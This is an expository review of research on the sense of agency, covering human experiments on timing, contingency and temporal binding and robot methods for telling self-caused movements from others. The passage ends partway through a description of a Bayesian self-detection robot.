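# Sense of agency in artificial systems: from timing and causation to the attribution of intentions

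## What would it mean for a machine to have a sense of agency?

To have a sense of agency is to register an event as something one has caused oneself. Psychologists have long studied this in people, usually with small actions such as pressing a key to sound a tone, and roboticists have more recently tried to build a counterpart into machines. Suppose a robot arm presses a switch on a bench, and a third of a second later a lamp comes on. The switch may have turned on the lamp, but so may a timer or a technician using the wall switch. The robot's camera records the same images in all three cases, a dark bench and then a bright one. To determine whether it caused the light, the robot also needs a record of what it did and when, and some way to work out what that action should lead to.

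Legaspi, He and Toyoizumi (2019), in *Synthetic agency*, similarly describe an artificial system's sense of agency as the ability to infer whether an outcome came from itself or from another source. For robots, Butz, Hafner and Lanillos (2026), in *Building a robotic self*, pair the question "did I do it?" with "is this my body?". People rarely have to separate these questions, because their bodies usually move when they move them. Engineers do have to separate them, because a mechanism for answering one may be useless for the other.

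### Agency, ownership and intention

Agency is the capacity to act and thereby change things, and it does not require registering that one has done so. A spring-loaded door closer shuts the door every time without recording that it has done so, and a robot could switch on lamps all day in the same way. A sense of agency can also be mistaken. Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013), in *The experience of agency*, describe an experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues in which participants kept their arms still while another person's hands appeared where their own would normally be. When participants heard instructions announcing each movement in advance, they reported a high degree of agency over movements they had not made. With a robot, such a mistake is easy to detect because whoever built the test setup knows what the switch controls.

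Ownership is the sense that a body, or a movement of it, is one's own. *Agency and Anxiety*, following the philosopher Shaun Gallagher, distinguishes it from agency with the example of someone pushed from behind. The person who stumbles forward knows at once that they are moving, but also that they did not start the movement. Similarly, a technician might take hold of the robot's arm and press it down on the switch. The joint sensors would register that the robot's own arm had moved, but the robot would have sent no motor command, so the action would be the technician's.

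Experiments on people largely support the distinction between agency and ownership. In *Goal-Directed Movement Enhances Body Representation Updating*, participants rated their agency over a virtual hand at about 2.6 on average when they moved it themselves, and between −0.8 and −1.0 when the movement was passive. Their ownership ratings were between roughly 0.5 and 1.2 in all conditions, with no significant difference. *How Action Shapes Body Ownership Momentarily and Throughout the Lifespan* reports a similar result from Kalckert and Ehrsson, who used a movable rubber hand. Participants came to feel that the hand was theirs whether they or the experimenter moved it, but they felt a sense of agency only when they moved it themselves. The feeling of ownership was weaker when the experimenter moved the hand, so moving something oneself seems to help make it feel like one's own.

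An intention is a state that commits an agent to an action or a goal and guides what it does. An agent can intend an outcome without having a sense of agency over it, or the reverse. If a robot's arm knocks a lamp switch while reaching for a cup, a well-built robot should register that it turned on the lamp, even though it had not planned to. If it sets out to turn on the lamp but a technician does so first, it should register that it did not cause the light to come on. What else a system needs before anyone should credit it with intentions depends on which of several philosophical theories of intention one accepts.

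### Feeling, judgement and the word "sense"

Synofzik and colleagues divide the sense of agency into two levels. The feeling of agency is an automatic, non-conceptual registration of whether one is the agent. The judgement of agency is an explicit belief about who the agent was, based on the feeling and whatever else one knows, such as that nobody else is in the room. They point out that crickets, which probably have no concepts, distinguish sensory events they have produced from events with outside causes. It must therefore be possible to tell self from world, at least in part, without anything like a belief.

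Legaspi and colleagues give an example in which someone has to rely on judgement. A boy fires a toy gun and misses, but the target falls anyway. He will infer that he caused it if he is alone, but he has little reason to think so if other children are shooting too, even though his own movement is the same in both cases. In the robot, a feeling of agency would be a low-level signal that rises when the light arrives as predicted. A judgement would be something like a log entry or a spoken report to the technician about who turned on the lamp. The two can conflict, for example when the light comes exactly when the robot predicted but the robot also has a message that someone is testing the circuit.

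"Feeling" is an awkward word for a signal in a machine, and the literature does not use it consistently. *Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue* defines the sense of agency as the subjective experience of causing one's actions and their consequences. Synofzik and colleagues also speak of experience, but explain it as the "registration" that one is the initiator, which a device could in principle perform. Butz and colleagues suggest leaving phenomenal experience, what it is like to be the system, out of discussions of a robot's self, at least at first. This concedes less than it may seem to, because the link between mechanism and experience is disputed even for humans. *The feeling of agency hypothesis* criticises the evidence that researchers usually offer for the dominant view, that low-level motor control produces a distinctive experience of agency. It contrasts this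 view with a simpler one, on which such control is largely unconscious and has no special feel.

On the functional reading, a robot has a sense of agency over the lamp if an internal state reliably distinguishes the lights it caused from those it did not, and if it uses that difference in its later behaviour. Researchers can test this, and in one respect more easily than in people. Georgie, Schillaci and Hafner (2019), in *An interdisciplinary overview of developmental indices and behavioral measures*, note that researchers can directly access a robot's algorithm and the information it processes, whereas those studying people must work from behaviour, brain imaging and self-report. They also ask how anyone could measure a "subjective" experience in a robot. The functional test does not show whether a machine that passes it feels anything.

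### Efference copy and reafference

The signal from a sense organ does not by itself show what caused it. When the eyes turn, the image slides across the retina much as it would if the room had moved. In *Das Reafferenzprinzip*, von Holst and Mittelstaedt (1950) introduced the terms biologists still use to discuss this problem. Physiologists at the time started from the stimulus and asked what response followed. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed "a complete reversal of the usual way of looking at the system" (quoted in *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*), which meant starting from the outgoing command and asking what happens to the sensory input it causes. They called this self-produced input reafference, and input from outside causes exafference. They supposed that the nervous system separates the two by keeping an internal copy of the motor command,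 the efference copy, and using it to subtract the reafference from the total input.

Von Holst and Mittelstaedt's best-known evidence came from blowflies, and Fukutomi and Carlson (2020) explain its logic in *A History of Corollary Discharge*. When the scene drifts to the right, a fly reflexively turns right to follow it. When the fly itself turns left, the scene also sweeps rightward across its eyes, yet the reflex does not pull it back. Either the reflex switches off during voluntary movement, or the fly's nervous system discounts the visual motion it expects. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt rotated the fly's head by 180 degrees about its long axis, which reversed the direction of visual flow. If the reflex were off, this should have made no difference, but once the fly started to turn, it kept circling. The efference copy was now set to cancel motion in the wrong direction, so it added to the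 reafference instead of removing it, and the reflex drove the fly further round.

The same review describes a nerve pathway that distinguishes active from passive movement. The dogfish senses water flow with hair cells along its body, and its own swimming would overwhelm them. The nerve fibres that damp these cells are active when the fish swims and silent when an experimenter moves it through the water. The damping signal accompanies the command to swim, as it must if it is to distinguish the fish's own movements from those imposed on it.

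Calling this signal a copy raises a difficulty. Hoffmann (2018) observes in *Anticipations in Perception and Action Control* that a command to the eye specifies contractions of several pairs of muscles, while the resulting reafference is a shift of patterns across the retina. One cannot be subtracted from the other, so the copy must somehow contain a prediction of the sensory effect. Hoffmann also cites an experiment in which the physician Kornmüller paralysed people's eye muscles and then told them to look to the right. Their eyes did not move and the retinal image did not change, yet they saw the surroundings jump to the right. This makes sense if a shift was predicted but no real shift occurred to cancel the prediction.

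Robots face the same mismatch because they send commands to motors but receive pixels from cameras. Engineers address this with a forward model, a learned function that predicts the next sensory state from the current state and the action. A comparator then checks the prediction against the actual input and treats a match as a sign that the robot caused that input.

All this applies first to the body, and the lamp is not part of the robot's body. In *Sense of Agency for Movements*, Christensen and Grunbaum (2018) argue that researchers often fail to distinguish control of one's movements from control of outside events. The comparator began as a model of motor control, and they find it problematic to make it predict every kind of sensory consequence. This matters for the robot because its arm's geometry is fixed enough for it to learn what a command will do to the arm, but a motor command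 doesn't indicate whether a switch controls a lamp. The robot can only learn that from how presses and lights go together over time.

### Order, contiguity, contingency and cause

The modern study of causal learning goes back to David Hume, who held that people cannot observe causation directly and must infer it. Buehner (2014), in *Time and causality*, lists the cues in that tradition as temporal priority, contiguity and contingency. Msetfi, Wade and Murphy (2013), in *Context and Time in Causal Learning*, write that any of these cues can mislead on its own.

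Temporal priority, or order in time, can only rule causes out. If the lamp was on before the arm touched the switch, the press did not turn it on. If the lamp came on afterwards, the press may not be the cause, since many unrelated events also follow it. Contiguity, the closeness of two events in time, narrows the possible causes but is still weak evidence, because a lamp that blinks once a second will light up within a second of any press.

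Contingency takes in the occasions on which the robot did nothing. It measures how much the probability of an outcome changes when the action is performed:

contingency = P(outcome given action) − P(outcome given no action)

Psychologists write the contingency between an action and an outcome as ΔP. It runs from +1, where the outcome always follows the action and never occurs without it, through 0 to −1, where the action reliably prevents an outcome that would otherwise occur. Suppose a robot's record covers 200 short intervals. The robot presses a switch in half of them and notes for each interval whether a lamp came on.

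| | Light with press | No light with press | Light without press | No light without press | Contingency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp 1 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 |
| Lamp 2 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

A robot that counted only how often a light followed a press would find 80% for both lamps and treat them alike. Pressing makes no difference to how often Lamp 1 comes on. People are sensitive to the second term of the formula. *Investigating the sense of agency and its relation to subclinical traits* describes an experiment by Shanks and Dickinson in which a button press produced an outcome with probability 0.85 for every group of participants, while the groups differed in how often the outcome came unprompted. Ratings of control varied with the contingency, although the button worked equally well for everyone. (Roboticists also speak of "sensorimotor contingencies",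 by which they mean regular mappings between movements and sensations, and not this number.)

The formula's result depends on timing because someone has to decide how long an interval lasts. For example, a lamp might come on exactly three seconds after every press and at no other time. The robot records 100 seconds in one-second intervals and makes ten well-spaced presses. None of the ten intervals with a press contains a light, and ten of the other ninety do, so the contingency is 0 − 10/90, or about −0.11. This implies that pressing makes the light slightly less likely, even though pressing is the only thing that turns it on. Msetfi and colleagues mention a corresponding error in people, who may count a success as a failure after a delay.

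Even a perfect contingency between an action and an outcome does not show that the action caused the outcome. Suppose a factory controller sends one signal that makes an arm press a switch and another, a moment later, that lights a lamp. The lamp lights shortly after every press and never without one, so the contingency is 1. Yet the press does not cause the light, and cutting the wire behind the switch would change nothing. To reveal this, someone would have to make the arm press the switch at moments the controller did not choose. This is an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside its usual causes instead of observing the value it takes.

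### Two meanings of "intentionality"

In psychology, "intentionality" often means being done on purpose. Buehner uses the word this way when he discusses whether an observed cause looks like an intentional action. In philosophy, it means being about something. A belief that the lamp is on and a fear of the dark both have intentionality in the philosophical sense, though neither is done on purpose.

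A robot that predicts when a lamp will light arguably has a state that is about the lamp, at least on a generous view of aboutness. It does not follow that the robot turned on the lamp on purpose, and an argument that infers one from the other because both can be called "intentional" is invalid. There are therefore two questions. Can a machine learn from the timing of events which of them it causes? If it can, would that show that it has intentions?

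## How do people judge from timing that they caused something?

Much of what roboticists try to build into machines comes from experiments in which people pressed a key or moved a mouse and then reported what they had done, or when. Wegner and Wheatley (1999) extended Hume's view of causation to the mind in *Apparent Mental Causation*, an influential account of how people arrive at such reports. They argued that people feel they have willed an act when they take their own thought about it to be its cause.

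Wegner and Wheatley give the example of a tree branch on a windless day. Someone looking at the branch thinks it is about to move, and it moves. They look away, look back, have the same thought, and it moves again. By then they would probably feel that they were somehow moving it. They would not feel this if the branch moved before the thought came, if something else moved instead, or if a lumberjack were visibly moving the branch. Wegner and Wheatley name three corresponding cues. The thought has to come shortly before the act (priority), match it (consistency), and be its only apparent cause (exclusivity).

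Priority is the cue that concerns timing. In 1999 there was little evidence on how long before an act the thought of it could come and still make people feel they caused it. Wegner and Wheatley offered two guesses. One was about three seconds, roughly how long people see an ambiguous drawing of a cube one way before it flips. The other was about 30 seconds, the limit of short-term memory without rehearsal. On either guess, a plan made days earlier contributes to that feeling only if it comes back to mind just before the act.

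The other two cues can override good timing. People who hold a weight on a chain often feel that it swings by itself, because the weight moves in the opposite direction to their hand and they lose track of how the two movements are related. Wegner and Fuller showed the effect of a rival cause by having students answer easy yes-or-no questions by pressing keys while another person's fingers rested on theirs. The students believed that this person could hear the questions too, and that their own task was to detect the person's tiny muscle movements, but the person heard nothing. The students answered 87% of the questions correctly, so the answers must have been their own, yet they attributed 37% of the influence to the other person.

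### A stop that somebody else made

Wegner and Wheatley tested priority with 51 students. Each sat opposite a confederate, an experimenter's assistant posing as another student. Both rested their fingertips on a small board mounted on a computer mouse, and together they moved a cursor in slow circles over a photograph of about 50 toys. Every 30 seconds or so the student heard music, the signal to stop. After each stop the student marked a point on a line from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", and the researchers converted the mark to a score from 0 to 100.

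The student's headphones also played words such as "swan", supposedly as a mild distraction. The confederate heard instructions instead, including four to steer the cursor to a particular toy and stop there. Each time, the student heard the toy's name 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it.

On average, the students rated these forced stops as 52% intended. Their ratings were higher when the word came 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, and lower when it came 30 seconds before or 1 second after. When the confederate let them choose when to stop, the average was 56%, so a well-timed word led students to claim about as much intention for a forced stop as for a free one. Wegner and Wheatley used the free stops to check whether students might have been helping to steer towards the toys they heard named. Students stopped on average 7.60 cm from a toy when they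 had heard its name and 7.83 cm when they had heard the name of something not in the picture, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The data are limited, however. The confederate could not always force the stop, which left between 27 and 40 usable ratings for each timing, and only eight students had usable ratings for all four. The scale is also hard to interpret, because even free stops scored only 56%. Since the students did have their hands on a moving board, someone who marked 60% may have been claiming a share in a joint action, which is a smaller mistake than claiming a movement that was entirely someone else's. The experiment does support the idea that a thought at the right moment makes people claim a larger part in an event.

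Wegner and Wheatley drew a much stronger conclusion, that it is an error to believe that conscious thoughts cause actions. Their experiment can't establish that, because it suggests only that the feeling can occur when the thought was not the cause. It doesn't show how often the thought is the cause in ordinary life. They accept that the real and apparent causes probably coincide some of the time.

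### Temporal binding

A rating of intention depends on how someone understands the question. In *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) asked people to judge when events happened, without mentioning agency. Nine people watched a clock hand that went round a screen once every 2.56 seconds, and reported its position when a given event happened. The event could be a key press they made when they chose, or a hand twitch that the researchers produced with a magnetic pulse over the brain's motor cortex. It could also be a tone, or the click of a magnetic pulse applied elsewhere on the head, which caused no movement.

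The participants first timed each event on its own, which gave their usual error. Then the researchers played the tone 250 milliseconds after the press, the twitch or the click, and measured how far the reported times shifted from that baseline. In the table's first two columns of figures, a plus sign means the event seemed later than it did alone. The last column combines the two shifts.

| First event | Shift of first event | Shift of tone | Change in perceived interval |
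|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | +15 ms | −46 ms | −61 ms |
| Induced twitch | −27 ms | +31 ms | +58 ms |
| Click without movement | −7 ms | −8 ms | −1 ms |

Relative to the baseline, a press and a tone 250 milliseconds apart seemed about 190 milliseconds apart, while a twitch and a tone separated by the same interval seemed more than 300 milliseconds apart. Haggard and colleagues called the shortening "intentional binding". "Temporal binding" is the more neutral name because it does not assume that intention causes the shortening.

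They then varied the delay with twelve new participants. When the delay was constant within a block of trials, the perceived time of the tone shifted towards the press by 97 milliseconds at a delay of 250, by 35 at 450 and by 11 at 650. When the delays came in random order, the shift was only 32 milliseconds at the shortest delay, and at the longer ones the tone seemed slightly late. Binding therefore depended on how closely the tone followed the press and on knowing when to expect it. The shift at a constant 250-millisecond delay also differed between experiments, from 46 milliseconds in the first to 97 in the second. A single measurement from one person would mean little without that person's baseline and a comparison condition.

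Psychologists soon adopted binding as an implicit measure of the sense of agency. *Temporal Binding, Causation, and Agency* (Hoerl, Lorimer and colleagues, 2020) summarises their reasons. People are supposed to rarely notice the feeling of agency and so report it badly, and direct questions invite biased answers. Asking people to judge the position of a clock hand seems to avoid both problems.

The comparison with the twitch is weaker evidence for the role of intention than it looks, because a hand jerked by a magnetic pulse is startling and differs from a key press in more than the lack of an intention. Tsakiris and Haggard (2003), in *Awareness of somatic events associated with a voluntary action*, found that the attraction reversed when a passive movement replaced the voluntary one. But Hoerl and colleagues cite an experiment by Borhani, Beck and Haggard in which the experimenter pushed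 the participant's finger down on the button, and the perceived interval between the press and the tone still shrank, although less than after a voluntary press.

### Causes that nobody intended

A belief that one event caused another could plausibly produce binding without an intention. People perceive time imprecisely, and they know that effects usually follow their causes closely. Someone who believes that one event caused another can therefore reasonably judge the two as closer together than their senses alone suggest. Bayesian models of binding express this idea mathematically. On this account, an intentional action produces binding because it is a cause, and any other cause should do the same.

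Early tests with machines seemed to contradict this, but in those experiments one computer both pulled down a lever and sounded the tone, so the lever did not cause the tone. In *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* (2012), Buehner avoided this problem by using a separate machine that pressed the button itself. Participants had to press another button exactly when they expected a light to flash. The flash came 500, 900 or 1,300 milliseconds after their own press, after the machine's press, or after a signal light that did not cause it.

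With 46 participants, predictions averaged 27 milliseconds early after their own press, 36 early after the machine's press and 6 late after the signal. In a second experiment with 40 participants, all three averages were early, by 29, 45 and 11 milliseconds. Predictions after the person's press and the machine's press did not differ reliably in either experiment, but both differed from predictions after the signal. Buehner concluded that "causal binding" would be a better name. However, his participants showed when they expected the flash, which is not quite the same as reporting afterwards how long the interval had seemed.

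In an earlier experiment by Buehner and Humphreys, described in *A causal view of the sense of agency* (Tramacere, 2021), participants made the same responses to the same stimuli in two conditions. They learned in one condition that their response would cause the next stimulus, and in the other that their response would merely come before it. The shift in timing occurred only when they believed their response was the cause.

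Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional binding without intentional action*, went further by trying to remove the intention while keeping almost everything else. Anil Seth, a co-author, explains the design in a 2019 post of the same name on his blog NeuroBanter. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and judged the time between a button press and a tone. In the active condition, they pressed a virtual button with a virtual hand that followed their own. In the "fake hand" condition, they kept still but saw the virtual hand press the button and felt a tap on the finger when it did. In the third condition, the button went down with no hand in sight.

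Binding was equally strong for the real press and the fake one, and weaker when the button moved by itself. In a follow-up, participants reported more agency for the real press, so the sense of agency differed between the two conditions even though binding, which was supposed to measure it, did not. Seth concedes that the fake condition also lacked the sensations of a moving limb, which the researchers could not reproduce.

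### A failed replication

Others have not repeated this result. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, ran three versions of the virtual-reality experiment with 26 people each. The true intervals were 200, 400 and 800 milliseconds, an average of 467. The table gives the average estimates, and a lower estimate means stronger binding.

| Version | Real press | Fake hand | Button alone |
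|---|---|---|---|
| Each interval in its own block | 271 ms | 335 ms | 308 ms |
| Intervals in random order | 315 ms | 351 ms | 346 ms |
| Random order, replay of the participant's own movements | 378 ms | 410 ms | 411 ms |

The real press produced the strongest binding in all three versions. The evidence that it differed from the fake hand was overwhelming in the first version but moderate in the other two, including the one closest to the original. Seeing a hand press the button never produced stronger binding than seeing the button move by itself.

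Wiesing and Zimmermann suspected that participants in the original study tended to give middling estimates, which would hide differences between conditions, but their own data did not support this. They now tentatively blame the earlier study's hand-tracking cameras, which can lag or lose track of the hand and so might have made the timing of both real and replayed presses less precise.

They conclude that binding is tied to intention and not to causation. The link to intention has some support, although the real press also differed from the fake one in the movement itself. The claim about causation does not follow, because in all three conditions a button went down and a tone followed, so the participants always had a cause and an effect to link. Without a condition in which the first event did not cause the tone, the experiment can show that acting adds something to binding, but not that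 causation contributes nothing.

Other comparisons of voluntary with passive movement have had mixed results. *Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) cites Kirsch, Kunde and Herbort (2019) and a 2024 study as evidence that the two do not always differ in binding. Hoerl and colleagues, however, report that binding has typically been stronger for voluntary action. Together, these findings suggest that intention is not necessary for binding, but that acting oneself often strengthens it.

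### One mechanism or two?

Hoerl and colleagues consider two explanations for this pattern. In the first, believing that one event caused another shortens the perceived interval between them, and the motor system shortens it further when the cause was one's own voluntary movement. In the second, only the belief shortens the interval, and acting oneself makes the belief stronger. They favour exploring the second explanation because research on causal learning already offers reasons why people's own involvement should affect the strength of this belief. It would also connect binding with a related illusion, in which people who believe a later event caused an earlier one report the two in reverse order.

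Both explanations predict stronger binding for voluntary actions, so the results of Wiesing and Zimmermann fit either. A better test holds the movement constant and changes the belief, as Buehner and Humphreys did. If the motor system shortened intervals on its own, some binding should have survived when participants thought their response merely preceded the next stimulus. None did, which favours the single mechanism, though one experiment with instructed beliefs is limited evidence. A finding by Cai and colleagues (2024) also suggests that learning plays a role. After participants had controlled a virtual hand for a time, they showed more binding when they merely watched it "act".

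Tramacere responds to the dispute by redefining the sense of agency. On the usual view, it accompanies goal-directed action. She proposes that it arises when someone represents their own action as causing an effect, and that binding can still measure it because binding depends on representing causes. An advantage of her definition is that, unlike one based on the action alone, it distinguishes performing an action from registering its consequences.

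Binding does not identify the cause. Buehner's participants anticipated the flash at least as early after the machine's press as after their own, even though they knew whether they or the machine had pressed. Binding can be evidence that someone has linked two events as cause and effect. To treat it as evidence of a sense of agency, a researcher also needs to know that the person took their own action to be the cause, and the interval does not show this.

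### Who pressed and who chose

Recent work with computers shows that binding and explicit judgement can differ. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, asked people to instruct a computer, which responded with an action that led to a further outcome. Participants' estimates of the intervals showed binding between the instruction and the computer's response, but not for the final outcome. Yet they judged that they had caused the outcome when it was meaningful and their instruction had been specific.

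Didion and colleagues treat binding as a measure of the feeling of agency, and infer that people lack this feeling for what a computer eventually does on their instructions. If binding measures causal belief instead, the result could mean that people readily link an event to the step just before it, but less readily to an earlier step. On either interpretation, someone who judged what they had caused by how close together events seem in time would miss effects they caused through an intermediary.

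Timing is even less informative about where a choice came from. Toida writes about "forcing", the techniques magicians use to steer a spectator towards a particular card while the spectator feels free to take any of them. The spectator does pick up the card, so the link between action and outcome is intact, and binding concerns only that link. Toida cites one study in which having a choice of action changed people's ratings of agency but not binding, and another in which having more options increased binding. Ratings and binding may be related, but neither can substitute for the other.

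Wegner and Wheatley review a laboratory version of forcing. Brasil-Neto and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to participants' motor cortex while the participants chose which index finger to move. The pulses biased them towards the finger on the side of the body opposite the stimulation, especially when they responded quickly, yet they still felt that they were choosing. Wegner and Wheatley caution that Brasil-Neto and colleagues gave few details of how they assessed this feeling.

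A thought that comes after an act can't have caused it, just as pressing a switch after a light comes on can't have turned it on. When the order is right and the gap is short, a person has some reason to suspect that they were the cause, and a stronger reason if they know how long the effect normally takes. But Wegner and Wheatley point out that something the person is unaware of may cause both the thought and the act, in which case the thought would still come just before the act. In the cursor experiment, a student would have learned more about who was stopping the board by trying to keep it moving past the swan than from the timing of any word.

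## How can a robot learn from timing which movements are its own?

A robot has one advantage over the students in the cursor experiment, because its controller can log every command and when it was sent. But the log doesn't show where in the camera image a command's effects will appear, or how long they will take. To find this out, roboticists borrowed a method from research on infants.

The psychologist John S. Watson proposed in *Detection of self*, a 1994 chapter, that infants identify their own bodies by how reliably what they see follows what they do. A leg that moves every time the infant kicks, and at no other time, is probably the infant's own. Something that responds only some of the time, such as a parent, is probably outside the body.

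In *Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception*, Bahrick and Watson (1985) found that five-month-olds can detect whether a video matches their own movements. The infants saw a live video of their legs beside one that did not match their movements. They looked longer at the mismatched video, even when they could not see their legs directly, so they must have compared the picture with the movement they felt. Infants can also control things such as a mobile tied to the leg with a ribbon, but Bahrick and Watson point out that only a mirror or a live video reproduces the movement almost perfectly.

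### Finding the delay

Stoytchev (2011), in *Self-detection in robots*, turned Watson's proposal into a procedure for a robot arm that could bend at the shoulder, elbow and wrist. The arm carried six coloured markers, and a camera on a tripod filmed it at 30 frames per second. The software could track the markers but had no information about which were on the arm.

The robot first had to find out how long its arm took to respond to a command. To do this, it made random movements, which roboticists call motor babbling. For each command, the software randomly chose which joints to move and how far. It issued 500 commands over about 45 minutes, roughly one every five seconds.

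Whenever a marker started to move, the software calculated how long ago the most recent command had gone out. It sorted these delays into a histogram covering six seconds, with bins one-thirtieth of a second wide. Movements caused by the commands clustered around one delay, while unrelated movements spread across the whole range. The software then discarded every bin with less than half as many entries as the fullest one and averaged the rest.

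Two recordings of the arm on its own gave delays of 1.029 and 1.045 seconds. The arm had a slow controller, and Stoytchev mentions a more advanced robot with a delay of half a second. He then added a second arm that moved independently. Because he had only one robot, he flipped footage of the same arm and pasted it into the picture. The extra movements put entries in almost every bin, but too few to pass the threshold, and the estimate was again 1.029 seconds. With six markers fixed to the wall behind the arm, it was 1.036 seconds.

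The robot also needed a limit on how far a delay could differ from the average and still count as a match. Stoytchev set this limit at 25% of the average delay, so with an average of 1.035 seconds, a movement counts as timely if it starts between 0.776 and 1.294 seconds after the command. He based the limit on Weber's law, a finding from psychology that how well people and animals can tell two durations apart depends on the ratio between them. Estimates for animals range from about 10% to 30%. The spread of the recorded delays would work poorly as a limit because it is too small after the software discards the emptier bins and too large if it keeps them all.

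### Watson's two indices

A single timely movement may be a coincidence, so Stoytchev's software kept two running scores for each marker, which he took from Watson:

sufficiency index = timely movements ÷ commands

necessity index = timely movements ÷ all movements of the marker

A command is sufficient for a movement if the movement always follows it, and necessary if the movement never happens without it. (Stoytchev defines his sufficiency and necessity indices this way in words, but his formulas swap the two names.) The software classed a marker as "self" if both indices were above 0.75, and otherwise as "other".

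Suppose the robot issues five commands, five seconds apart, and one marker starts to move six times.

| Latest command | Marker starts to move | Delay | Timely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | Yes |
| 5 s | 6.1 s | 1.1 s | Yes |
| 10 s | 10.9 s | 0.9 s | Yes |
| 10 s | 13.0 s | 3.0 s | No |
| 15 s | 16.0 s | 1.0 s | Yes |
| 20 s | 21.2 s | 1.2 s | Yes |

All five commands were followed by a timely movement, so the sufficiency index is 1. Five of the marker's six movements were timely, which gives a necessity index of 5/6, or about 0.83, so the robot classifies the marker as "self". If camera noise produced two more apparent movements outside the window, the necessity index would fall to 5/8, or about 0.63, and the robot would classify the marker as "other", even if it was on the arm.

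These indices differ slightly from contingency because the necessity index also depends on how often the robot acts. The two lamps whose lights followed 80% of the robot's presses both have a sufficiency index of 0.8. Lamp 1, which came on just as often without a press, has a necessity index of 80/160, or 0.5, and Lamp 2 has one of 80/100, or 0.8. Only Lamp 2 passes, which is the right result. But if the robot pressed the switch in 180 of the 200 intervals, Lamp 1 would come on 144 times with a press and 16 times without. Its necessity index would be 0.9, and it would pass both tests even though pressing makes no difference to it.

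Stoytchev's robot largely avoided this problem by acting rarely. With a command every five seconds or so, the window of about half a second covers only a tenth of the time, so about a tenth of an unrelated object's movements should fall inside it by chance. The necessity indices he found for the independently moving arm match this, at between 0.10 and 0.12.

The sufficiency index needed a correction, because not every command moves every part of the arm. Three joints can move in seven combinations, and only four of these move the shoulder markers, so even with perfect tracking these markers would move after only about 57% of commands. Stoytchev therefore calculated the index separately for each combination and required only one of the seven to exceed 0.75. This gives an unrelated marker seven chances to pass, but the highest score for any marker on the other arm was 0.23.

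With these rules, the robot classified all twelve markers correctly when the independent arm was in view, and again when the other six markers were on the wall. In both tests, every marker on the robot scored at least 0.84 on both indices and no other marker scored above 0.23, so the exact threshold mattered little. Stoytchev notes as a limitation that the coloured markers made the task easier, because the software did not have to work out which patches of the image belonged together.

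Stoytchev also showed the robot a live picture of its arm on a television. At first, three of the six markers failed the test because the arm often moved out of the picture. One marker was visible only 62% of the time. For each marker, he then had the software ignore any command after which that marker was visible in less than 80% of the frames, and five of the six passed. The sixth, a yellow marker, was hard to track because its colour on the screen was close to that of the wall behind it, and its necessity index stayed at 0.64.

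Stoytchev counts "self" as the correct answer for the television picture, though the picture is not part of the robot's body. The indices measure only control by the robot's commands, and those commands do control the picture. A shadow, or a cup in the robot's gripper, should also be classified as "self" for the same reason. If a technician repeatedly moved the arm by hand, the markers' necessity index would fall, so the method detects agency over movements, not ownership of a body. To tell its arm from the picture of it, the robot needs other information, such as touch. In *Yielding self-perception in robots through sensorimotor contingencies*, Lanillos, Dean-Leon and Cheng combine touch with vision and the sensing of joint positions so that a humanoid robot can tell whether a change comes from inside or outside its body.

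### The arm that copied

In another test, Stoytchev pasted in a second arm that repeated each of the robot's movements 0.66 seconds later. The histogram now had two peaks, one near 1.0 seconds from the robot's own arm and one near 1.7 seconds from the copy. Both peaks were above the cutoff of half the maximum, so the software averaged across them and got 1.36 seconds, which was not the typical delay of either arm.

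To classify the markers, Stoytchev set the delay to 1.035 seconds by hand instead of using this estimate, and the robot then classified all twelve correctly. The copying arm was easier to rule out than the independent one because its movements began about 1.7 seconds after each command and so almost never fell inside the window. An independent arm's movements sometimes fall there by chance.

With its own estimate of 1.36 seconds, the robot would probably have done much worse, classing its own arm as "other" along with the copy. A tolerance of 25% gives a window from 1.02 to 1.70 seconds, with the robot's average delay almost exactly at the lower edge and the copy's at the upper edge. Roughly half of each arm's movements would have been timely, too few for a necessity index above 0.75.

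Stoytchev left the procedure unchanged. He cites evidence that animals rewarded after several different delays learn the average, and argues that nobody encounters continuous copying in ordinary life. He also mentions an easy fix: choose the shorter delay when there are two peaks. That should work against anything that copies the robot by reacting to it, since a reaction has to come later. It wouldn't work if one controller drove both arms and the other arm had faster motors. It also wouldn't solve the problem of a copy that lagged by less than about a quarter of a second, because the copy's movements would mostly fall inside the window even if the robot had its own delay exactly right.

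More data would not have helped, because another 500 commands would only have made both peaks clearer. Each peak marked something that moved at a regular delay after the robot's commands. Such a delay is good evidence that an object's movements are connected with the commands, but it does not show whether the connection runs through the robot's own joints, through something that reacts to the robot, or through a common cause.

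### From a time window to competing models

People near a robot often react to what it does, so a milder form of copying is quite likely in practice. Gold and Scassellati (2005), in *Learning About the Self and Others Through Contingency*, had already tried this use of timing on Nico, a robot with the head, arm and upper body of a one-year-old child. Nico moved its arm at random and recorded how long after each command it first saw motion. It dropped the most extreme 5% of these delays and used the range of the rest as its time window, which changed little after about 20 measurements. The delays averaged around 600 milliseconds and varied over a range of almost 400 milliseconds. Nico then labelled any patch of motion that first appeared within the window as "self".

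To test this, a volunteer shook her hand as soon as Nico moved. In 15 of 44 trials, Nico labelled some part of her hand as its own. A narrower window would have excluded more of her movements, but also more of Nico's own, because the software detected the arm's motion at irregular delays. The software mainly detected motion at the edges of the arm, and could miss it altogether when the black arm passed in front of a dark shadow.

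Gold and Scassellati suggested that a robot could also use the speed of a response to judge what kind of thing produced it. An almost immediate response probably comes from the robot's own body, a slower one from an object the robot has set in motion, and an even slower one from a person. The hand-shaking trials suggest that the ranges of response times overlap, at least with a camera and software as imprecise as Nico's.

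When delays overlap, a single movement is weak evidence of who made it. In *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"* (2007), Gold and Scassellati gave Nico a method that accumulates evidence. About nine times a second, the software records whether each object in view is moving and whether Nico's arm motors are running. It then calculates how probable the whole record would be under each of three models of the object.

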